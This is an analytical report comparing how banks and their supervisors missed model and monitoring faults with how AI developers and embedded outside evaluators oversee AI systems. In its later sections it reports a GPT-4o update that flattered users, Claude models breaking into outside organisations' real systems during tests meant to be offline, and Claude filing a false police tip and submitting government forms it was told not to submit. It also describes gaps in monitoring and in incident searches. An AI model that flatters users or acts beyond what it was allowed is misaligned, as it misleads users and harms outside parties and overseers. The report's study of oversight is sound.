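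The average of 251 days is probably too low for the faults discussed here. The database excludes monitoring gaps that cause no financial loss, however long they last. It also excludes losses that nobody has discovered yet, which particularly affects recent years. Suppose a third of faults take one year to find, a third take three and a third take eight. The true average is four years, but among faults that began two years before the data ends, only the one-year group will have been found, so the average will appear to be one year. The researchers cut off the last part of their data to reduce this problem, but no cut-off can recover faults that take ten years to find.

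### How people find fraud

Unlike the loss data, surveys of fraud investigators record how each case was exposed. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which employees or managers enriched themselves at their employer's expense. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Just over half of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from suppliers.

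Banks and other financial firms accounted for 439 fraud cases. Tips exposed 40% of these, and the typical fraud lasted eight months, compared with 12 across all industries.

Automated monitoring of transactions and data found at most one fraud in 20, but it found them sooner. The median fraud lasted seven months when automated monitoring exposed it, eight when someone reconciled the accounts, 12 when the organisation received a tip and 24 when it learned of the fraud only from the police. Software may find the kinds of fraud that are easy to spot early, while the rest come to light when colleagues notice something odd, so we can't conclude that better software would have found the 12-month frauds in seven months.

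Tips may be less useful for finding model errors than fraud, because colleagues are more likely to notice a dishonest employee's expensive car or a missing invoice than a wrong timestamp. But staff at Metro, U.S. Bank and TD knew something was wrong with their monitoring, and junior staff at National Australia Bank exposed the losses. The survey therefore supports giving employees a way to report problems, although the 43% isn't an estimate of the share of model faults they would find.

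The survey gives less convincing evidence that fraud training increases tips. ACFE says employees with training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip. It bases this on where the employees who gave tips worked: 71% were at organisations that offered training and 29% were at organisations that did not. But 67% of all surveyed organisations offered training, so about 67% of the tips should have come from them even if training made no difference. Adjusted for this, employees at organisations that offered training were about 1.2 times as likely to submit a tip, which could easily be due to other differences between the organisations.

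The hotline comparison has a similar problem. Frauds lasted a median of 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 17 months at those without. But 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. Larger organisations were also much more likely to have internal auditors, which might explain some of the difference.

### The faults that nobody publishes

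None of the 15 faults clearly came to light through routine monitoring or reconciliation. However, the published cases are unlikely to be typical, because a fault that a bank catches in its first week rarely leads to an enforcement order.

The table shows that a certain kind of fault can last for seven years, but not how often this happens, because outsiders see only the faults that become public. Suppose banks have 1,000 model faults in a year. Routine checks catch 900 of them within weeks, and one of these becomes public. The other 100 last for years, and regulators publish orders about ten of them. Outsiders then see 11 cases, ten of which (91%) escaped routine checks, even though those checks caught 90% of all faults.

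JPMorgan's VaR model could also have stayed out of the public record, but the 101 days became public because the losses were enormous. In December 2012 the bank's chief financial officer told the SEC that the bank had no model change to disclose because it had reversed the change before filing its quarterly report in May, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. By this reasoning, a bank could adopt a faulty model and drop it between two filings without telling investors.

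There seem to be few published accounts of a backtest catching a serious fault before it did harm. Banks have little reason to write them, and supervisors normally keep such findings confidential. The Bank of England's pandemic survey comes fairly close. About a third of the banks noticed worse performance within months, but the survey doesn't describe how they noticed or what they did.

The best-documented successes come from Metro, after it had found its timestamp error. In March 2020 the bank compared the accounts in its main records with those in the monitor and found 125 missing out of 374,593, or about one in 3,000. In July it compared customers and found 3,135 missing out of 1.14 million. Staff then loaded the missing records by hand. The Financial Conduct Authority considered these checks inadequate because they were occasional and left out transactions. That is a reasonable criticism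 of the bank's controls as a whole, but the checks did find small gaps that nobody would have noticed from the number of alerts.

Metro's internal auditors also caught the coding error in the bank's review of its missed transactions. The review started in July 2019 and the audit took place in late 2020, so the error lasted less than a year and a half. Correcting it led to 29 more reports of suspicious activity. These two successes are public only because the regulator was explaining a fine for an earlier failure.

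### Which practices have the best evidence?

Most of the faults had already produced a warning, so a bank may gain more from acting on warnings than from finding more of them. However, the evidence is stronger for practices that find faults than for practices that act on warnings. The ranking below is by strength of evidence, so a practice near the bottom may still be important.

Completeness checks, which compare the monitor with the original records, exposed the full size of Metro's gap in 2019 and then found much smaller ones in 2020. The same check would have caught JPMorgan's missing orders. According to the law firm Hickman & Rose's *Metro Bank*, the Financial Conduct Authority criticised NatWest, HSBC, Santander and Metro over automated monitoring within about three years, and faulty data feeds were a recurring theme. The check takes little effort and uses simple arithmetic, but it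 can't detect when a monitor receives every transaction and applies the wrong rules.

Limits that stop activity automatically rank second because of one unusually clear comparison at Citigroup, where hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken order and soft warnings stopped none of it. This is only one incident, but the trader, order and market were the same for both controls. Automatic limits are dangerous when they act against customers and have a high error rate, as Bank of America's account freezes did. They are best suited to actions that are easy to delay and hard to reverse.

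Checking a model against a second, independent measure had mixed results. It exposed Moody's coding error and JPMorgan's false prices, and a separate risk screen alerted Citigroup's trader within eleven minutes. But JPMorgan and Credit Suisse dismissed second measures that gave correct warnings, and UBS had several measures with the same mistake. In the Moody's case and the dispute over JPMorgan's prices, the useful measure belonged to another firm, which could trust it whatever Moody's or JPMorgan thought. An internal team can give some of this protection if it has its own data and can take a disagreement to someone outside the business.

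Below-threshold testing ranks fourth, mainly because the detailed evidence comes from one bank. At U.S. Bank, the tests measured missed cases very well. The December 2009 memo quantified those cases about 50 months before an examiner found evidence of the caps, but the bank later stopped the tests. There is a good argument for ranking the tests higher, because their statistical logic doesn't depend on what U.S. Bank did with them.

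Protected staff warnings have by far the largest sample, but it concerns fraud and is better evidence for the value of tips than for the effect of protection. In the bank cases, the usual problem was that nobody acted, not that staff were afraid to speak. U.S. Bank's programme head wrote two memos and eventually got two investigators. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank's own review, concluded that escalation had been poor in the first quarter of 2012. Protection from dismissal is worth having, but a warning also needs a named recipient who has to answer it in writing.

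The evidence is weakest for deadlines for closing alerts. Credit Suisse had no timetable for resolving breaches, and they piled up, but none of the 15 cases shows a deadline leading to a repair. The end date on the bank's temporary limit for Archegos achieved nothing. A strict deadline can also make things worse. If 400 alerts arrive each day and 30 investigators can each read ten, they have to close 100 unread or rush through all of them to meet it.

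A safer rule would send an overdue alert to a more senior person instead of closing it. A bank could test this by introducing the rule in a randomly chosen half of its teams and having independent reviewers reopen a sample of closed alerts from both halves. Within a few months, the bank would know whether the teams with deadlines close alerts faster but miss more suspicious cases.

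## Did resident examiners notice in time, and can the arrangement work at AI companies?

The largest US banks have had government examiners working in their offices for years, but supervisors uncovered only one of the 15 faults, U.S. Bank's alert caps. At JPMorgan in 2012, examiners received notice of the breached limits and the planned model change but learned about the London Whale from the press. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), examiners recognised serious problems but acted too slowly. In the second half of 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic's chief executive cited bank supervision as a precedent.

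### From an examination to an order

According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E* (Zeissler and Metrick, 2019), the OCC had about 65 staff stationed at JPMorgan in 2012, 60 in New York and five in London. They read the bank's regular reports on risk and profit, met its managers, and carried out about 60 examinations a year, each lasting three to six weeks and covering one part of the business. Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

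After each examination, the OCC writes to the bank's senior managers about the improvements it recommends or requires. It also rates the bank on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. If the bank doesn't fix a problem, the OCC can lower a rating, seek an informal agreement, issue a formal order or impose a fine.

The OCC lowered one of JPMorgan's ratings in July 2012, sent the bank 20 matters requiring attention that autumn, issued an order in January 2013 and fined it $300 million in September 2013. The order came a year after the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) first exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit, and by then the bank had already lost the money.

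### What the examiners at JPMorgan had in front of them

| What reached the OCC | What the OCC did |
|---|---|
| Early 2011: notice that the CIO had been over a stress limit for seven weeks | Asked for an explanation, got no details and dropped the matter |
| January 2012: a monthly management report without its usual CIO section | Didn't ask for the section |
| January 2012: notice that the CIO was over its VaR limit and that a new model would cut the figure sharply | Didn't ask why |
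| First quarter of 2012: daily notices of breached limits | Stored them, with no sign that anyone used them |
| February and March 2012: no reports from the group that checked the CIO's prices | Asked for them after the first press stories |
| 25 April 2012: a weekly summary showing losses of $1.4 billion | Missed it, because the examiner who would have analysed it was on holiday |

The examiners received notice of the first VaR breach in mid-January, about 11 weeks before the press stories appeared on 6 April. The OCC's lead examiner at the bank admitted the stories came as a surprise.

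JPMorgan made the examiners' work harder. The CIO kept renaming and merging its portfolios, and its profit reports didn't show the derivatives book separately. At a quarterly meeting in late January, the CIO's finance chief told the OCC that risk-weighted assets would fall from $70 billion to $40 billion, but didn't mention that the traders planned to do this by selling large amounts of credit insurance. Ten days after the press stories, the bank told regulators that it had lost $580 million in the first quarter, when its internal figure was $719 million.

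Still, the bank's evasiveness doesn't explain why nobody asked about the new model. The OCC knew that the CIO was over its limit, that a new model would bring it back under, and that the limit would stay the same. Even someone without access to the trading book could have seen that this let the traders take about twice as much risk. The missing price reports were also easy to notice, since they normally arrived every month. A list of expected documents, with someone assigned to check for each and a substitute to cover holidays, would have addressed several of the problems in the table.

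In 2013 a team of foreign regulators advised the OCC to move its resident examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices. The team expected the move to help examiners communicate with one another and to make them more independent, in fact as well as in appearance. Examiners who work outside the banks may hear less from bank staff informally, but at JPMorgan the warnings came in routine reports that examiners could have read anywhere.

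### Open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve's examiners did better at spotting SVB's problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Fed's April 2023 review. Six dated from November 2021, when examiners criticised basic parts of the bank's liquidity management, including its stress tests.

The ratings changed more slowly. Examiners didn't lower SVB's governance rating until August 2022, and they were still preparing a downgrade for interest-rate risk when the bank collapsed the following March. They also began work on an informal enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

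In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating problems were often unclear and lacked measurable criteria. US law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but SVB's reported capital looked adequate until shortly before it failed. GAO therefore asked Congress to consider requiring supervisors to act on other signs of trouble too.

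Suppose supervisors had to lower a bank's rating whenever a serious finding stayed open for a year, unless a senior official signed a reason not to. SVB's liquidity findings would have triggered this rule in November 2022, four months before the bank failed. By then interest rates had risen and its bonds had already lost much of their value, so a downgrade might only have made the collapse more orderly. A six-month limit would have triggered the rule in May 2022, when the bank could still have protected itself against part of the later rise in rates. But some problems take longer than six months to fix, so a limit that short would lead to many downgrades of banks that were making good progress.

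### Fewer findings or earlier ones?

US agencies have since made it harder for examiners to issue findings. The OCC and the FDIC proposed the change in October 2025 and finalized it in August 2026, in the same rule that narrowed the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. Examiners must now prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies and processes, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

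Banks had complained for years that findings were inconsistent and often had little to do with financial risk, according to the law firm Winthrop. *Bank Supervision*, from the think tank American Action Forum, predicts that the rule will curb overreach by examiners and lower compliance costs, but says much depends on how the agencies apply it. SVB gives this argument some support, because a bank with 31 open findings can work hard on the easy ones and report steady progress while its main risk grows.

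JPMorgan is a better example for the other side, because an examiner who had to show a material risk to the whole bank would probably have struggled to justify a finding in January 2012. The new VaR model had not yet cost the bank anything. An examiner could have objected to the thin testing, the manual spreadsheets and the convenient timing, but these all look like concerns about process. When losses later stood at $2 billion, the OCC's head of large-bank supervision wrote that "there isn't a safety issue with these numbers". Even the final loss was only about 3% of the bank's equity.

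The OCC (2026) says the agencies will consider each institution's risks, and examiners can still raise smaller concerns as non-binding observations. But SVB was slow to fix even binding findings. The agencies could keep most of the new rule's benefit by treating a few process failures as material in themselves, starting with a model change that brings a bank back under a limit it had breached.

### Evaluators move into Anthropic and OpenAI

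In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this pledge and rejects the comparison. Anthropic gave the access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

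OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's.

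| | OCC examiners at a bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All the bank's affairs, by law | Similar to an employee's, by agreement | Selected models, tests and records |
| Funding | Fees from the banks | No payment from Anthropic, but free use of AI models | No payment from OpenAI, but free computing |
| Publication | Findings usually confidential, formal orders public | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
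| Redaction | The OCC decides what to release | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
| Power to compel | Orders and fines | None | None, but it can appeal to a board committee |

Bank examiners have far more power than the evaluators, but the evaluators can tell the public more. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether an internal threshold had been crossed, which a bank examiner could hardly have done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The disagreement became public almost four months after the date it concerned.

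### What readers can't see

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but the company can remove much of the evidence. METR's first large study under the new access examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss.

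The earlier terms gave Anthropic more control over publication. It could have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the company's risk assessment, but it redacted nothing. This is probably because these reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, whereas the later team had seen much more material worth withholding. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how open a company is.

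OpenAI's arrangement also restricts what evaluators can publish from conversations with its employees. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor doesn't cover one group of computers. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't check it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

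The rule has the advantage that a written confirmation is harder to make misleading than the vague assurance the CIO's finance chief gave the OCC, and easier to hold against the company later. But it would be safer if Apollo could publish the engineer's statement, marked as unconfirmed, after giving OpenAI a fixed time to respond.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but less sense when it finds that the company's tests are poor, because outsiders can't exploit that and may be relying on the test results.

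### Would evaluators like these have caught the Whale?

Employee-like access would have helped with the missing reports. Someone who can search a company's internal systems doesn't depend on management to send the right document, and could have found the CIO's new management report even though the OCC didn't know it existed. Such access is also the best argument for working inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is still using a model internally, and an evaluator who tests only the finished product is too late to catch them.

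OpenAI's assessors will find this kind of searching harder. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Such an employee may well decide to say nothing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

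Access helps less when warnings arrive but nobody reads them. The METR team behind the November study was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The OCC had 26 times as many people at JPMorgan and still missed the breach notices, so a larger team doesn't guarantee that warnings get read, but a very small one has to choose carefully what it reads.

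If two and a half evaluators each read 40 records of AI agents' work a day, they would get through 5,500 in eleven weeks. Even if a random sample of that size contained no serious problems, more than 5,000 records in a total of ten million could still have one, at 95% confidence.

AI can read far more than people can, and METR used most of the free model access it got from Anthropic to analyse data. If the models were Anthropic's own, which seems likely, a weakness they share with the models under review could cause METR to miss a problem. METR could check for this by giving part of the data to another developer's model and reading a random sample by hand.

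Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. This is correct, and it is the biggest difference between METR and a bank examiner. After JPMorgan disclosed the size of its losses in May 2012, the OCC could insist on daily meetings. METR can ask for meetings, publish its concerns or leave. Anthropic can also end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its examiners, so METR has a reason to be careful about how it criticises the company.

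SVB's examiners had the power METR lacks and didn't use it in time, so a legal mandate alone wouldn't produce quick action. A company could partly make up for METR's lack of power by agreeing in advance how it will respond to a finding. For example, it might promise to answer in writing within two weeks and to pause the affected work if it misses the deadline. The promise would still be voluntary, but outsiders could see when the company broke it.

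Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees. METR acknowledges these ties. But METR is arguably more financially independent of Anthropic than the OCC is of banks. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and, according to Bot Mutiny, took no payment from Anthropic for the study. Fees from the banks it examines fund the OCC, and a bank that dislikes it can apply for a state charter to switch supervisors. Social ties are harder to deal with than financial ones because few people outside the companies have the necessary skills. Rotating staff regularly and having an outsider review each report would help.

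AI evaluators also have less to measure against than bank examiners. The OCC could compare the CIO's VaR with a limit, even if it didn't act on the result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. The dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold illustrates this, since two informed parties looked at much of the same evidence and couldn't agree whether the models had crossed it. In such cases the evidence matters more than the verdict, so heavy redaction does more harm than it would in a routine audit.

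Under its terms, Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. If the OCC's examiners had kept such a record in early 2012, it would have shown their simplest mistake, which was not asking for the CIO's missing price reports. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will see the evidence that OpenAI removes from the public version.

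## Which of these failures have already appeared in the monitoring of AI systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of faults in their deployed AI systems. Several resemble the bank failures, with tests missing problems that customers noticed and reviews leaving out some of the records. Most of the AI faults lasted days or weeks, compared with a median of about three years for the bank faults. The two exceptions lasted months, and in both, no customer was in a position to complain.

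| Fault | Began | First signal | Discovered | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flatters users | 24 April 2025 | Testers' unease before launch | 27 April | Rollback from 28 April |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | User complaints | By 4 Sept | New routing from 4 Sept |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 Aug 2025 | User complaints | By 2 Sept | Rollback on 2 Sept |
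| Claude sometimes skips the likeliest word | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | User complaints | By 4 Sept | Rollbacks from 4 to 12 Sept |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | User complaints | Intended from the start | Reversal on 7 April |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | User complaints | By 10 April | New version on 10 April |
| Word limit makes Claude Code worse | 16 April 2026 | Wider tests | By 20 April | Reversal on 20 April |
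| Claude reaches the internet from closed tests | By Jan 2026 | OpenAI's report of a similar failure | July and Aug 2026 | Automatic blocking |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Spam mark on the police site | By 7 Oct | Changes to training |

The seven faults in products took between four days and about six weeks to fix. These times may make the developers look better than they are. The developers have not been in business long enough for a fault to last ten years, and if they retire a model after some months, an undiscovered fault in it may never be found.

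All seven also began with a change the company had made on a known date, and none was a case of drift. As with banks, this may be partly because drift is harder to prove.

### A model that users liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

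Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the good test results and user feedback. It launched the new version and later called that the wrong decision.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had less excuse than OpenAI, because the contrary measure it dismissed in early 2012 was a dollar figure it could have checked. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling, and a company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would launch very little. Some of the testers were also more worried about tone and style than about flattery.

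The UBS case is a closer match in one respect, because the bank's risk measures all shared one mistake. At OpenAI, user ratings influenced both the training and the trial, so the trial was likely to miss the same problems as the training. More data would not have helped. If 55% of users prefer the new version, a trial with 10,000 comparisons establishes that preference beyond reasonable doubt, but gives no information about whether they prefer it because it flatters them.

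OpenAI could have measured the behaviour that made the testers uneasy. Suppose staff write 200 questions in which the user is plainly mistaken, and the old version agrees with the user in 20 cases and the new one in 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. Writing the questions might take a few days, a modest delay for a product with 500 million weekly users.

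OpenAI recognised the problem on the third day after the rollout began. Late that Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This fallback worked, unlike UBS's plan to sell assets that nobody wanted. However, a short delay doesn't guarantee little harm, because in four days a ChatGPT update can reach far more people than the 10,729 whom Commonwealth Bank's calculator affected in four years, and a rollback can't undo what users did on the model's advice.

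OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users therefore had no warning, like a bank whose vendor changes a credit model without telling it. The flattery was easy to notice, though, unlike a slight change in a credit score. OpenAI has since promised to announce even small updates and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its other metrics are good.

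### Three faults at the same time

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how it spread the work made this much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16%.
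- **Stray characters.** From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- **Skipped words.** Claude writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and then choosing among the likeliest. New code exposed an old fault that sometimes removed the likeliest word from the choice. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause.

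Anthropic's evaluations, the standard sets of tasks it uses to score its models, did not detect the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another was that the first fault affected too few requests to change the overall results much. Suppose Claude normally fails 10% of tasks, but 30% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%, and an evaluation would need more than 300,000 tasks for a rise that small to reach three standard deviations. If engineers sort the results by type of server, 100 tasks on each type would normally be enough.

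The small share of misrouted requests also made it hard to see how many people the fault affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too.

This is the same kind of coverage gap as JPMorgan's, where nobody tested the connection that brought in the exchange's data. Anthropic tested its models regularly, but not continuously on the systems customers were using, so its results provided little information about what happened to a request on the way to the model. It has since promised to run evaluations continuously on those systems. The big difference is that programmers noticed Claude's mistakes within weeks, while JPMorgan's missing orders bothered nobody.

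By late August, developers were sharing examples widely, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly cutting quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the routine change, but Anthropic had no good way to match complaints with recent changes and didn't immediately see the connection. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different models, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

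Privacy protections also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). Banks have no real equivalent of this problem because their investigators can open any customer's transactions.

A programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) criticised Anthropic for relying on broader evaluations when it seemed to lack simple software tests. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator. The step in Claude that selects the most likely words has a right answer, so engineers can give it a list of numbers and check that it returns the largest. But the bug came and went depending on what else the computer was doing, and even on whether debugging tools were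 on, so a single test might easily have passed. Engineers would have needed to repeat it on the live servers under normal load.

Business customers had little chance of finding the first fault themselves. A firm could have sent Claude the same 200 test questions every day, a method that works well for a vendor's credit model. But with 0.8% of requests misdirected, only one or two of those questions would have gone to the wrong server, and Claude would probably have answered them acceptably. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18%, so a firm testing there would have seen almost no sign of the fault, even during the worst hour for Anthropic's direct customers.

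Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check this, but three separate bugs explain the mixed symptoms better than a deliberate reduction in quality would.

### Claude Code gets worse again

Anthropic began investigating a new round of complaints in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model.

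In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because the tool had been taking so long over some tasks that it appeared to freeze. In internal tests, results were slightly worse and waits were much shorter. Anthropic told users about the change inside the product, and they could reverse it in the settings, but most kept the default. After users complained, Anthropic reversed the change, 34 days after making it. None of the bank failures matches this product decision, because Anthropic knew it would make results slightly worse and disclosed the change.

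The second was a bug in a change meant to save computing. Anthropic wanted to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again at every later step. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The change got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

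Claude Code's bug affected only sessions that had sat idle for an hour, and automated tests seldom leave a session idle that long. Metro Bank's timestamp error was similar, because an old test account wouldn't have triggered it. In both cases, the testers used the system differently from the customers. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version it sells.

The third change was an instruction to keep messages short, which Anthropic added on 16 April after weeks of testing in which its evaluations showed no loss. Four days later, a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them. A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model solves 70% of 200 tasks, a drop of three percentage points means six fewer solutions, and random variation between two runs is typically about nine. An evaluation would need nearly 2,000 tasks for the drop to reach two standard deviations,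 or fewer if the two versions tend to fail on the same tasks.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, but six months later its evaluations again missed faults. It may well have kept the promise, since the earlier faults were in the servers and the later ones were in the product. A test designed around the last fault doesn't necessarily help with the next one. Anthropic's latest remedies include longer trial periods and gradual launches, which are more promising because they don't depend on guessing what will go wrong. If 5% of users get a new version first, Anthropic can compare their complaints with everyone else's.

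Anthropic also later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. When given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. A single bug is weak evidence, and the experiment doesn't measure precision. If a reviewer also objected to 50 harmless changes for every bug, people would soon dismiss its objections, as Citigroup's traders dismissed their pop-up warnings.

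### Faults with no customer to complain

The two slowest discoveries came from Anthropic's own testing. In some cybersecurity evaluations, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online, and Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

Rep. Casar's office published a letter to Anthropic about these incidents. It cites Anthropic's own account that the earliest incident then known happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to the letter, nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this point, though a critical politician has a reason to put it strongly.

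The review initially missed one incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online. Staff came across these in August while assembling files for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident from January, about seven months after it happened.

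Metro's review of its missed transactions had a similar gap at first. In each case the company searched carefully, but the list it searched was incomplete. An outside review in 2026 also found that OpenAI had left some training runs unmonitored, and OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the size of the problem, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic could get a better estimate by hiding made-up incidents among the transcripts. If it hid 59 and the search found them all, the company could be 95% confident that the search catches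 at least 95% of incidents like those.

The false police tip also came from an automated exercise. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police, who hadn't known about the tip until then, found it marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

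The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. Only the second part could count as slow escalation, like TD Bank's silence after it learned how much its monitoring was missing. The first part is a detection failure, which faster reporting wouldn't shorten. A company that notices within a day and reports within a week therefore needs different fixes from one that notices after ten weeks and reports the next morning.

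Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several more cases, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic judges that those it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude submitted forms on a government site when it should have stopped before that step. The best comparison is with Citigroup's soft warnings and hard blocks. An instruction not to submit a form is a soft control because it works only if the model follows it, whereas software that blocks the submission is a hard control. Blocking every form would make Claude useless for booking a train ticket, but it would take very little away from an exercise on random web pages.

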